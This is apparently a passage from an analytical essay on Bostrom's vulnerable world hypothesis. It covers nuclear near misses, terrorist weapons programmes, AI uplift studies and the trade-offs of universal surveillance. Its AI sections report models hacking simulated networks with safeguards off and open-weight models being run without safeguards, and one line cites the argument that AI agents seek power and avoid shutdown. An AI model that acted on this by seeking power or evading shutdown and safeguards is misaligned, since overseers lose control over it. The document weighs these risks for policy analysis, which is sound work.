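| 5% | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 0.02% | practically 100% |

If the yearly chance of a nuclear attack had been 5% or 10%, eighty-one years without one would have been very unlikely, so those who expected ruin within a few years were almost certainly wrong about the odds. But a yearly chance of 1% is quite consistent with the record, and would still make an attack more likely than not within a century. Bostrom's hypothesis is that disaster comes at some point, and the record is much weaker evidence against that than against a prediction of disaster by 1960.

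Laplace's rule of succession gives a similar result. It treats every yearly rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start, then adjusts for the record. After n quiet years, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after 81 quiet years the chance of another 81 is 82/163, or about 50%. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it gives half its weight to rates above 50%. Giving more weight to lower rates would raise the estimated chance of another 81 quiet years.

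The record also suggests that the typical nuclear state has probably had less than a 1% chance per year of using the bomb. Adding together the years each country has had it gives roughly 500. If the risk had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of no use since 1945 would be only about 0.7%. This calculation treats states as independent, however. Each has been watching the others, and fear of retaliation may be why none has used the bomb in that time.

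One nuclear attack would not necessarily devastate civilization. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, mentions estimates that a superpower exchange at the time of the Cuban missile crisis could have killed more than 200 million people. Two hundred million was roughly 6% of the world's population of about 3.1 billion, well short of the 15% in Bostrom's definition, though the economic collapse might have met his economic threshold. The death toll would depend heavily on smoke from burning cities. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that, after a war between the United States and Russia, this smoke could ruin harvests so badly that more than five billion people would die. If that is right, such a war would pass the 15% threshold several times over. Even then it would not clearly be a terminal error, because billions of people would survive.

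### How close were the near misses?

A record without catastrophe can owe a lot to luck. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that may be weighted. People can learn from how each toss landed, and also from whether the coin wobbled on its edge before falling. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a near miss of this kind. President Kennedy later put the chance that it would lead to war at between one in three and even.

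*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 as near uses of nuclear weapons. Five involved the escalation of a conflict, including two confrontations between India and Pakistan. Others were false alarms. In November 1979 American officers saw signs of a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape into the warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

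The outcome of two of the incidents depended on one person's judgement. In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) states that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. By most accounts, American ships harassed one of them with practice depth charges, its captain thought war had begun, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

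Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals saved it more than once by disobeying the rules. Both men criticized a decision while it was being made, which is what a fallibilist wants. But they were there by chance, and another officer on duty that night might have believed what the screen showed.

In *"On the brink"—really?*, Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and judged that their closeness to nuclear war ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful. On this view, it was not luck that somebody doubted the satellite warning, because militaries choose and train cautious people and expect warning systems to fail.

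The record also puts some limits on this disagreement. If all thirteen incidents had been as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was, with a one-in-three chance of war each time, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 0.5%. At one in ten, it would have been 25%, and at one in a hundred, 88%. (Three of the thirteen were part of the Cuban crisis, so they are not really independent.) A typical incident was therefore probably much safer than Cuba seemed to Kennedy, but we can't tell from the absence of war alone whether it was ten times safer or a thousand.

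Near misses also give people a chance to correct errors without a disaster. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies. Lewis and colleagues think much remains to be done despite such improvements. They say that in 2007 an American bomber flew across the country with six nuclear-armed missiles, apparently without its crew knowing, and that in 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic.

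### Can survivors learn anything from having survived?

People can look back on the Cold War only because it did not kill them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this kind of selection distorts estimates of how likely rare catastrophes are. Their examples are mostly natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but the same reasoning applies to man-made ones such as nuclear war.

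Suppose that a huge eruption had a probability P of happening at some time in humanity's past, and that humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories in which people are still around to ask, the share that contain an eruption is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the chance of an eruption, P, is 50%, and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 10%. Out of a hundred possible histories, fifty have no eruption, and people survive in all of them. The other fifty have an eruption, and people survive in five. That leaves 55 histories with people in them, of which only five, or 9%, include an eruption. Someone who estimated P from how often survivors find an eruption in their past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for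 events that would certainly kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out half of the evidence. He agrees that people who have survived for a long time tend to observe such eruptions less often than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, because they would be much less likely to last that long if it were high. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is about as reliable as it looks.

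Thomas explains this with the example of a researcher who studies ten people aged a hundred on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. The finding is no evidence about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians, but it is good evidence if he picked the ten when they were young and all of them reached a hundred. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case, because nobody chose our history for study on the grounds that we had survived.

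The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (SSA is the self-sampling assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's place among all observers) applies the question to the Cold War and mentions a universe with a hundred worlds where nuclear risk is low and a hundred where it is high. Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone is 0.1% on each low-risk world and 5% on each high-risk one. After 81 years, about 92 of the low-risk worlds and about two of the high-risk ones would still have people. All the surviving worlds would have the same record of no such war, but someone who knows only that their own world has survived should think it much more likely to be a low-risk one.

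Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. Survival is evidence, even when nobody could have observed the alternative. The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than it may appear to, because most nuclear wars people have feared would leave many survivors. If a war in 1962 had killed 6% of humanity, the other 94% would have known about it. Substituting 94% for Q as a rough measure, with P at 50%, changes the estimate by only 3%.

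A more serious problem with relying on the record is that it covers only a period when a few governments could destroy cities and hardly anyone else could. Survival is good evidence that the yearly risk of extinction in such a world is not high. We can infer very little from it about a world in which thousands of laboratories or millions of people hold comparable power, because nobody has lived in one.

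### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

The nuclear record also provides little evidence about people who do not fear retaliation. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. Aum had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and trained scientists. Its legal protections as a religious organisation also made the police slow to investigate.

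Aum first tried biological weapons, attempting to produce botulinum toxin and, in 1993, spreading anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Geneticists later found that the anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines and practically harmless to people. The group then turned to the nerve agent sarin. Its 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people, and the police at first suspected an innocent resident. About nine months later, its attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

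Aum rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and the sarin was impure. The way Aum was run probably hampered it too. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for the Center for a New American Security, concluded in 2011 that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted the way members developed the weapons and judged their progress. People were afraid to bring Asahara bad news. A closed group that wants to kill a great many people has the weakness that Popper found in closed societies, and in Aum's case this probably reduced the harm it did.

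Al-Qaeda's efforts went less far. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. In the early 1990s his associates tried to buy uranium, apparently from swindlers, and in 2001 he talked with a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist. The group also began an anthrax project in Afghanistan under a member with a biology degree. As far as anyone knows, it never obtained a strain that could cause disease, and the American invasion broke up the work in autumn 2001. In its deadliest attack, on 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners.

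In a memo found on a computer in Kabul, bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that al-Qaeda had become interested in such weapons only because its enemies kept saying in public how easy they were to make. This counts against open criticism, because the public warnings gave al-Qaeda the idea. The warnings also seem to have been exaggerated, since al-Qaeda did not find the weapons easy to make.

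The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax at an American army laboratory. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later said that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the material and skill that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked, but he did not try to kill as many people as he could.

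All these attacks did serious harm, but none came close to devastation on Bostrom's scale. Killing 15% of today's population would mean about 400,000 times as many deaths as on 11 September. The attacks show that some well-funded groups will try to get weapons that kill indiscriminately, but also that people have rarely had both the desire for such a weapon and the ability to make one.

### How many people would want to?

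Nobody has counted the people who would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom's guess of more than one person in a million is at least a hundred times Deutsch's. Even Aum and al-Qaeda may not be examples, since Asahara expected his followers to inherit the world and bin Laden wanted to change who ruled it.

Airline pilots provide a rough check on how likely fatal defection is, because each of them can kill a planeload of strangers if he is willing to die too. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Investigators have blamed about half a dozen airliner crashes since the early 1990s on a pilot's deliberate act, though governments dispute some of those findings. If airlines have employed very roughly 200,000 pilots at a time, that is about six cases in six million pilot-years, or one per million pilots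 per year.

This is close to Bostrom's figure, but a suicidal pilot who is willing to kill 150 strangers may be horrified by the thought of killing everybody, including his family. On the other hand, airlines screen their pilots, and a technology that anyone could use would reach people no airline would hire. The figure does suggest that screening and a respectable career don't reduce the chance of mass murder to zero. If 100,000 people held a fatal technology and were as ready to use it as pilots are to crash their planes deliberately, one of them would do so about once a decade.

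### Is AI giving more people the ability?

Aum had money and scientists but still failed to make effective biological weapons. AI could change that if it supplied the expertise such a group lacks. Controlled studies have compared people who have AI with people who have only the internet, and the results depend on whether participants write a plan or do laboratory work.

In a small trial that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people without specialist training wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they used the model. Experts gave their plans an average score of 63%, against 25% for the plans of those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stricter protections, and applied them as a precaution. OpenAI also applied stricter protections to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution that July, though it said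 it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

AI improved laboratory work much less. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with the internet alone. They had eight weeks to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

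That range widens greatly over a project with many steps. If the same factor applied at each of five steps, 1.4 would multiply to about five. The bottom of the range would multiply to about a fifth, meaning AI made success less likely, and the top to more than a hundred. The trial shows that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. We can't infer from it what a trained biologist could do with the same help, or what novices could do with the far stronger models of late 2026.

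None of these studies measured the chance of a devastating attack. Handling a virus successfully is much easier than making one that spreads around the world and kills a large share of those it infects. But a small group could most plausibly cause devastation through biology, because a contagious germ copies itself and one success could be enough. Modest evidence of help therefore matters more in biology than strong evidence would in most other fields.

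### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

The evidence on hacking is more recent and much stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 leading AI systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

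On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a harder network than the earlier one. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier network, did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

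The models received a goal and no further human help. They had to recover the administrator's credentials for the part of the network that held the fictional company's research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which many small groups and many individuals could afford.

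The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching or responding. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, as if they had already broken in. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or ordinary users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer weak points to exploit.

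Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The institute also treats the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have achieved more. An outside test on real software and hardware found more obvious limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

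Even with these limits, work that used to take a team of experts now costs less than a plane ticket for anyone who has the model without its safeguards. This could do serious harm, but on present evidence the harm would not amount to devastation in Bostrom's sense. The NotPetya attack of 2017, perhaps the costliest cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage, or roughly 0.01% of that year's world GDP, far below his economic threshold. An attack that kept electricity or water systems down across many countries for months could come much closer, but the Zero Energy test did not examine such an attack.

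### How long do the strongest abilities stay with a few companies?

OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts as long as its models run on computers it controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can download it and run it privately. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and a closed model from just under seven months earlier on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the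 testers asked again. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's got less far.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stays the same, a similarly capable open model will appear between March and June 2027. The institute warns that open models may not reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in 2026, so the wait could be longer. In the meantime, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have anything as good. Tabarrok describes this race. Defenders have a fair chance in computer security because a company can distribute a software fix around the world in days.

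Defences take longer to develop in biology. The institute measured only hacking and says that its results do not carry over to other abilities, so open models may not be equally close behind in biology. But if they were, their lag of four to seven months would be shorter than the time it took to develop Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and get it authorised in the United States.

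## Would universal surveillance and a world authority remove the danger?

If AI helped a small group make a contagious germ before anyone had a vaccine, the police would have to catch the group while it was still preparing. Bostrom's remedy depends on police doing this almost without fail in every country, and on a world authority that can compel reluctant governments to watch their people. The system could miss plotters, and the people who ran it could become a danger themselves.

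### How many plotters could the system miss?

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million gives about 8,000 plotters among eight billion people. Suppose that each makes one attempt a year and that a single success is fatal. To keep the yearly risk below 0.1%, a surveillance system would have to miss fewer than one attempt in eight million. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% would add up to almost 10% over a century.

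| Share of attempts stopped | Yearly risk if one success is fatal | Average wait for the first success | Average yearly deaths if each success kills a million people instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically 100% | under 5 days | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 55% | 15 months | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.8% | 125 years | 8,000 |
| All but one in 8 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1,000 |

Surveillance therefore seems to work much better against some black balls than others. If each attack destroyed one city, a system that stopped 99.99% of attempts would prevent the devastation of civilization, though attackers would still destroy a city in most years. If a single attack with a germ could kill everyone, the same system would probably let one through within two years.

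These figures are somewhat too strict because they assume 8,000 plotters every year. If the police locked up everyone they caught, only newcomers would be left. If 8,000 new plotters appeared over fifty years, or 160 a year, the system could miss one attempt in 160,000, but only after the first year.

The system would also have to watch almost everybody. If a thousand people escaped it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, they alone would use up the whole 0.1%. Any world authority would have more than a thousand senior officials, weapons scientists and security staff. Bostrom's design includes supervising the watchers, but somebody has to be at the top. People in positions of trust can commit mass murder, as some pilots have done by deliberately crashing airliners.

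The system could also make the opposite mistake and flag innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would flag eight million people, about a thousand for every plotter. Even that would require remarkable accuracy, because people are awake for nearly 6,000 hours a year, so the software would have to watch almost six million waking hours per false alarm. If it made one mistake in every thousand waking hours, it would raise about 47 billion false alarms a year.

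Checking eight million people a year is feasible. If each case took one investigator a week, the work would need about 170,000 investigators, a small fraction of the world's police. But only one suspect in a thousand would be a plotter, and the investigators would have to recognise plotters almost without fail. If they wrongly cleared one plotter in a thousand, eight of the 8,000 plotters would go free every year.

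A frightened government might lock people up without proof. Bostrom mentions a policy of detaining anyone who, judging by unreliable signs, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. If one person in a million is a plotter, a sign must be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among other people to raise the probability that someone is a plotter to 1%. Plotters without such a sign would remain free.

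### What surveillance programmes have found

Watchers can find plotters more easily if they know what plotting looks like. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) found that data mining helps companies spot consumer fraud but helps much less against terrorism, because investigators know so little about which patterns point to it. The report explained that fraud detection uses highly structured databases and improves through constant use. The committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", as quoted in the blog post *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008).

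A surveillance system meant to stop the release of a pathogen that could kill everyone would have few real plots to learn from, and if it missed one, nobody would be left to study the failure. A bank, by contrast, can learn from the frauds it fails to stop.

The best-documented test is the bulk collection of telephone records by the US National Security Agency (NSA) after the attacks of September 2001. The NSA gathered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then traced its contacts, those contacts' contacts, and one step further.

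Medine (2014), the chairman of a federal privacy board, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that after classified briefings the board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It had mostly supplied extra leads on people the FBI already knew about, or shown that foreign plots had no American connection. Two of the board's five members disagreed with two of its twelve recommendations and parts of its analysis. But a separate review group appointed by President Obama also concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

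Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which did little better. It produced one significant investigation between then and 2019, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). NSA analysts cited its records in 15 reports, only two of which gave the FBI new information. One of those two led agents to vet a person and take no further action. By the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's count, 14 court orders in a single year brought in records on more than 19 million phone numbers.

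Other reviews were more favourable. In July 2014 the same board examined a programme under which the NSA collected the messages of particular foreigners abroad. It found about thirty cases in which the programme had provided the first sign of unknown terrorists or plots. In Britain, David Anderson concluded in his official review of 2016 that the intelligence agencies had a proven need for several kinds of bulk collection. Surveillance can evidently find terrorists, and the American record suggests it works better when it targets suspects than when it covers everybody.

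None of these programmes collected as much information as the Panopticon would. Phone records do not show what people are doing with their hands. If the police knew that metal between two sheets of glass made a bomb, they could use cameras to spot someone assembling one. Bostrom notes that the cameras could also see whatever plotters typed, so encryption would not protect them. Universal surveillance should therefore work best against a known weapon whose preparation looks unusual, and less well against a germ made in a laboratory, where people do similar things all day for good reasons.

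The watchers would not know what to look for if nobody had thought of a particular black ball yet. If they learned of a dangerous recipe, they might have to share it with the people training the surveillance software, any of whom could leak it.

### A state that broke its own ban

Governments can build black balls too, as the Soviet Union tried to do. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons, and it was one of the treaty's three depositary states. Soon afterwards, it greatly expanded its secret germ weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make germs that resisted antibiotics.

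In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. That year Meselson took a team to the city, and they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

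Bostrom's supporters can fairly cite the Soviet biological weapons programme as evidence for a stronger authority. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and it did not restrain a state that thought its rivals were cheating. But the Soviet Union also had one of the most intrusive police systems in the world, which protected the programme's secrecy. Much of what outsiders learned came from two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992. Both had another country to go to. If a world authority ran such a programme, its scientists would have nowhere outside its control to take their evidence.

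### States that kill their own people

No terrorist group has come close to killing as many people as some governments have. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. He gives no sources for his death tolls, and some are doubtful. For example, he writes that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's people, but many of the dead had starved or died of disease. Still, most historians would accept his general point. The Chinese famine of 1959–61, which government policy largely caused, killed perhaps 30 million people, or about one in twenty of China's population.

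That famine also shows how a government can kill on this scale by mistake. Local officials were afraid to report bad harvests, so they reported enormous ones, and the state took grain that the villages needed. If a world authority's mistake killed the same share of the world's population, about 400 million people would die, a third of Bostrom's threshold.

In Cambodia, a worse case, about a fifth of the population died in less than four years of Khmer Rouge rule. The same share of today's world population would be 1.6 billion people, well above the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom counts as devastation.

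These cases allow a very rough estimate of the danger. Communist and fascist governments have ruled for roughly a thousand years in total, counting each country separately. If Cambodia is the only one of these countries to have lost more than 15% of its people to its own government, the rate is about one case per thousand years of rule, or 0.1% a year. A totalitarian world authority as dangerous as the average such government would therefore use up the whole 0.1% even if it caught every plotter. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because the estimate rests on a single case, and Cambodia was a small country coming out of a civil war. An elected authority that tolerated criticism should be much safer, but Bostrom's argument does not require one, and the cameras would still be there if a worse government took over.

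### Would the guardian protect itself first?

Tabarrok thinks that even a loyal guardian would become dangerous, because to protect humanity for centuries it must stay in power for centuries. AI safety researchers similarly argue that an AI agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.

Tabarrok concludes that the authority would treat opposition as a threat to its mission. At least 15% of the population might strongly resent living under it, so killing its opponents could itself amount to devastation. He also expects it to hold back harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, because economic change creates new groups who want a share of power, as merchants and industrialists did in feudal Europe. And because it would want better weapons than anybody else had, he expects it to keep the nuclear arsenal that Bostrom allows it and to search the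 urn for black balls.

The argument is strongest on weapons and criticism. An authority that must never lose control has a reason to stay better armed than everyone else, and a lasting excuse for treating its critics as dangerous. The step to mass killing is weaker. Many governments face opposition from far more than 15% of their people and do not kill their opponents, often because they find it easier to ignore, imprison or buy off a few leaders. A secure authority might also want fewer weapons than today's rival states do, since it would have no one to compete with. Tabarrok answers that people would still have reasons to fight if borders were abolished, since civil wars have been among the deadliest in history.

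He also doubts that a state with the power to solve a problem will solve it. Most governments could tax pollution within their borders, yet many subsidise fossil fuels because the subsidies please powerful groups. A world authority would have more layers of bureaucracy, and each voter would have less influence over it. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the safe first strike problem "trivial", since the authority could forbid the strike. That is true only if its leaders want to forbid the strike and never want to carry one out themselves.

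### Could surveillance create the people it is looking for?

The number of plotters might depend on how governments treat people. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. He fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads towards totalitarian rule, totalitarian rule produces more such people, and the increase seems to justify still more surveillance.

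Ćirković named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He also cites scholars on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, but he doesn't count would-be destroyers or compare free countries with unfree ones. Even the novel is mixed evidence, because Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

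Real cases are mixed too. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and the anthrax letters probably came from an American government scientist. But al-Zawahiri spent about three years in Egyptian prisons, where he was tortured, and some writers think this made him more violent. Egypt was a dictatorship, but hardly totalitarian.

If surveillance doubled the number of plotters to 16,000, the system could miss only one attempt in 16 million. Without such a system, the same doubling would raise the risk by only about 8%, under Bostrom's assumption about how many attackers a black ball might require. Because the number of plotters would then affect the risk so little, Ćirković can expect only limited benefit from his own remedy of deradicalising people, though he sees it as a way to buy time. He also proposes mapping future technologies so that researchers can avoid black balls, but such a map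 would be just as useful to anyone looking for one.

He concedes in a note that the world could be so unlucky that it needs Bostrom's remedy, a Panopticon or something similar, but he wants people to try less dangerous measures first.

### Who gets to declare the emergency?

In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who look for new advantages of strong governance, as Bostrom does, should look for new disadvantages too. Lawyers warn that extreme cases lead to bad laws, and Hanson suspects the same is true of extreme scenarios. One can imagine an unlikely disaster that only a world authority could prevent and another that only a world authority could cause, and it is very hard to say which should count for more.

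Hanson also doubted that individuals were becoming more dangerous, because nobody had shown him data on any weapon that proved it. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg rated the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal on one index of lethality per dollar. Hanson's challenge was a good one in 2018, and it remains unanswered for deaths. For hacking, the AI Security Institute's tests now provide something like the data he asked for, although they measure control of simulated networks, not harm.

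Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, worry that frightened governments use emergencies to take powers that escape normal scrutiny, and then keep them. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They argue that the threat of nuclear war made American government more secretive and gave one person the power to launch the missiles, without clearly making anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disasters' severity. That could be because governments that use such powers are already worse at disaster relief.

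Critics' most damaging point against Bostrom is that the organisations most likely to create a black ball, such as armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, are often the ones that would run the surveillance. Some of the most dangerous laboratories would therefore go unwatched.

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate on such measures before anyone adopts them. They expect a diverse public to be more cautious than a small group of experts. This may be true in calm times, but democratic approval offers less protection in the weeks after an attack, when Bostrom expects demand for surveillance to be greatest. In the weeks after the September 11 attacks, the House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1.

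A vote also has to settle who speaks for humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that a programme to protect "humanity" could be run by a global security elite and serve the interests of the states that are already strongest. The Soviet Union suspected the same of the Baruch Plan. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which someone can identify, from a risk, which is only a condition that might make harm possible. Security measures against a particular threat can end when the threat does, but they have no natural limit if they target everything that might someday become a threat.

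Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose proposed measures would become more oppressive only in proportion to the danger. But people would have to estimate the danger, and the officials best placed to do so would work for the agencies that gained power from a high estimate.

### Temporary, narrow or more accurate surveillance

Bostrom's defenders reply that the system could cover only a few laboratories or materials. That would remove much of the danger to politics, but it would miss a weapon that anyone could make at home. They also reply that the system could be temporary, ending once a vaccine or another defence had made the weapon harmless.

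The telephone programme ran on short-term approvals for nearly twelve years before the public learned of it. It began in late 2001 under presidential authorisations that lasted only 30 to 45 days each, and from 2006 a secret court renewed it about every 90 days. It became public only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents in June 2013. Medine had become chairman of the privacy board just days earlier. His board found no sign that officials had deliberately abused the records, but it concluded that the programme lacked a proper basis in law.

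After the leak, the correction came fairly quickly. Journalists published the documents, the board and the president's review group investigated, and within two years Congress voted to end bulk collection. So an open society can withdraw a surveillance power, but in this case one person had to break the rules first. The Panopticon would be designed to catch people who secretly copy dangerous information, and it would probably have caught Snowden.

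AI may make surveillance far more accurate. The National Research Council's committee wrote in 2008, before software could follow a conversation or describe what is happening in a video. A second AI system could check every alarm the first one raised. If each system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, only about 8,000 innocent people a year would be flagged by both, one for each plotter.

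This would solve the problem of false alarms, but not the problem of missed plotters. A second check can only clear suspects, so it can never find a plotter the first one missed, and it may release some the first one caught. Two systems trained on similar data would also tend to make the same mistakes, and a plotter who discovered such a mistake could exploit it anywhere in the world. Tabarrok adds that an AI that watches everyone and can send armed officers after them would be a grave danger if it malfunctioned or pursued the wrong goals.

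The best reply is that a flawed system of global surveillance and enforcement may still be much better than none. If 8,000 people a year tried to release a fatal germ and nobody stopped them, the first success would come in about an hour. A system that stopped 99.99% of them would give people fifteen months on average, which might be long enough to make a vaccine. If the threat were this severe, most people would reasonably accept the system despite a serious risk of tyranny. Tabarrok's and Hanson's objections are much stronger while nobody knows whether such a germ is possible, because the system's dangers would begin at once.

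### The risk of war on the way

Someone would also have to establish a world authority, and nine states could resist it with nuclear weapons. Tabarrok assumes that it would have to conquer them. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom defended pre-emptive strikes in some cases in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that if treaties failed to control a technology that could cause extinction, a country's mere decision to develop it would count as aggression, and other countries could justifiably override its sovereignty before it finished.

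A state that expected such treatment would have a strong reason to strike first or to hide its work. Trying to end the danger of a safe first strike could therefore provoke a first strike. Suppose that one nuclear state led the effort and each of the other eight had a 95% chance of giving up its arsenal without a fight. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all eight would do so would be about 66%. A refusal need not mean war, since the leader could back down. But a 10% chance of a devastating war while setting up the authority would about equal the risk from a century of missed plots under a system that kept the yearly risk at 0.1%.

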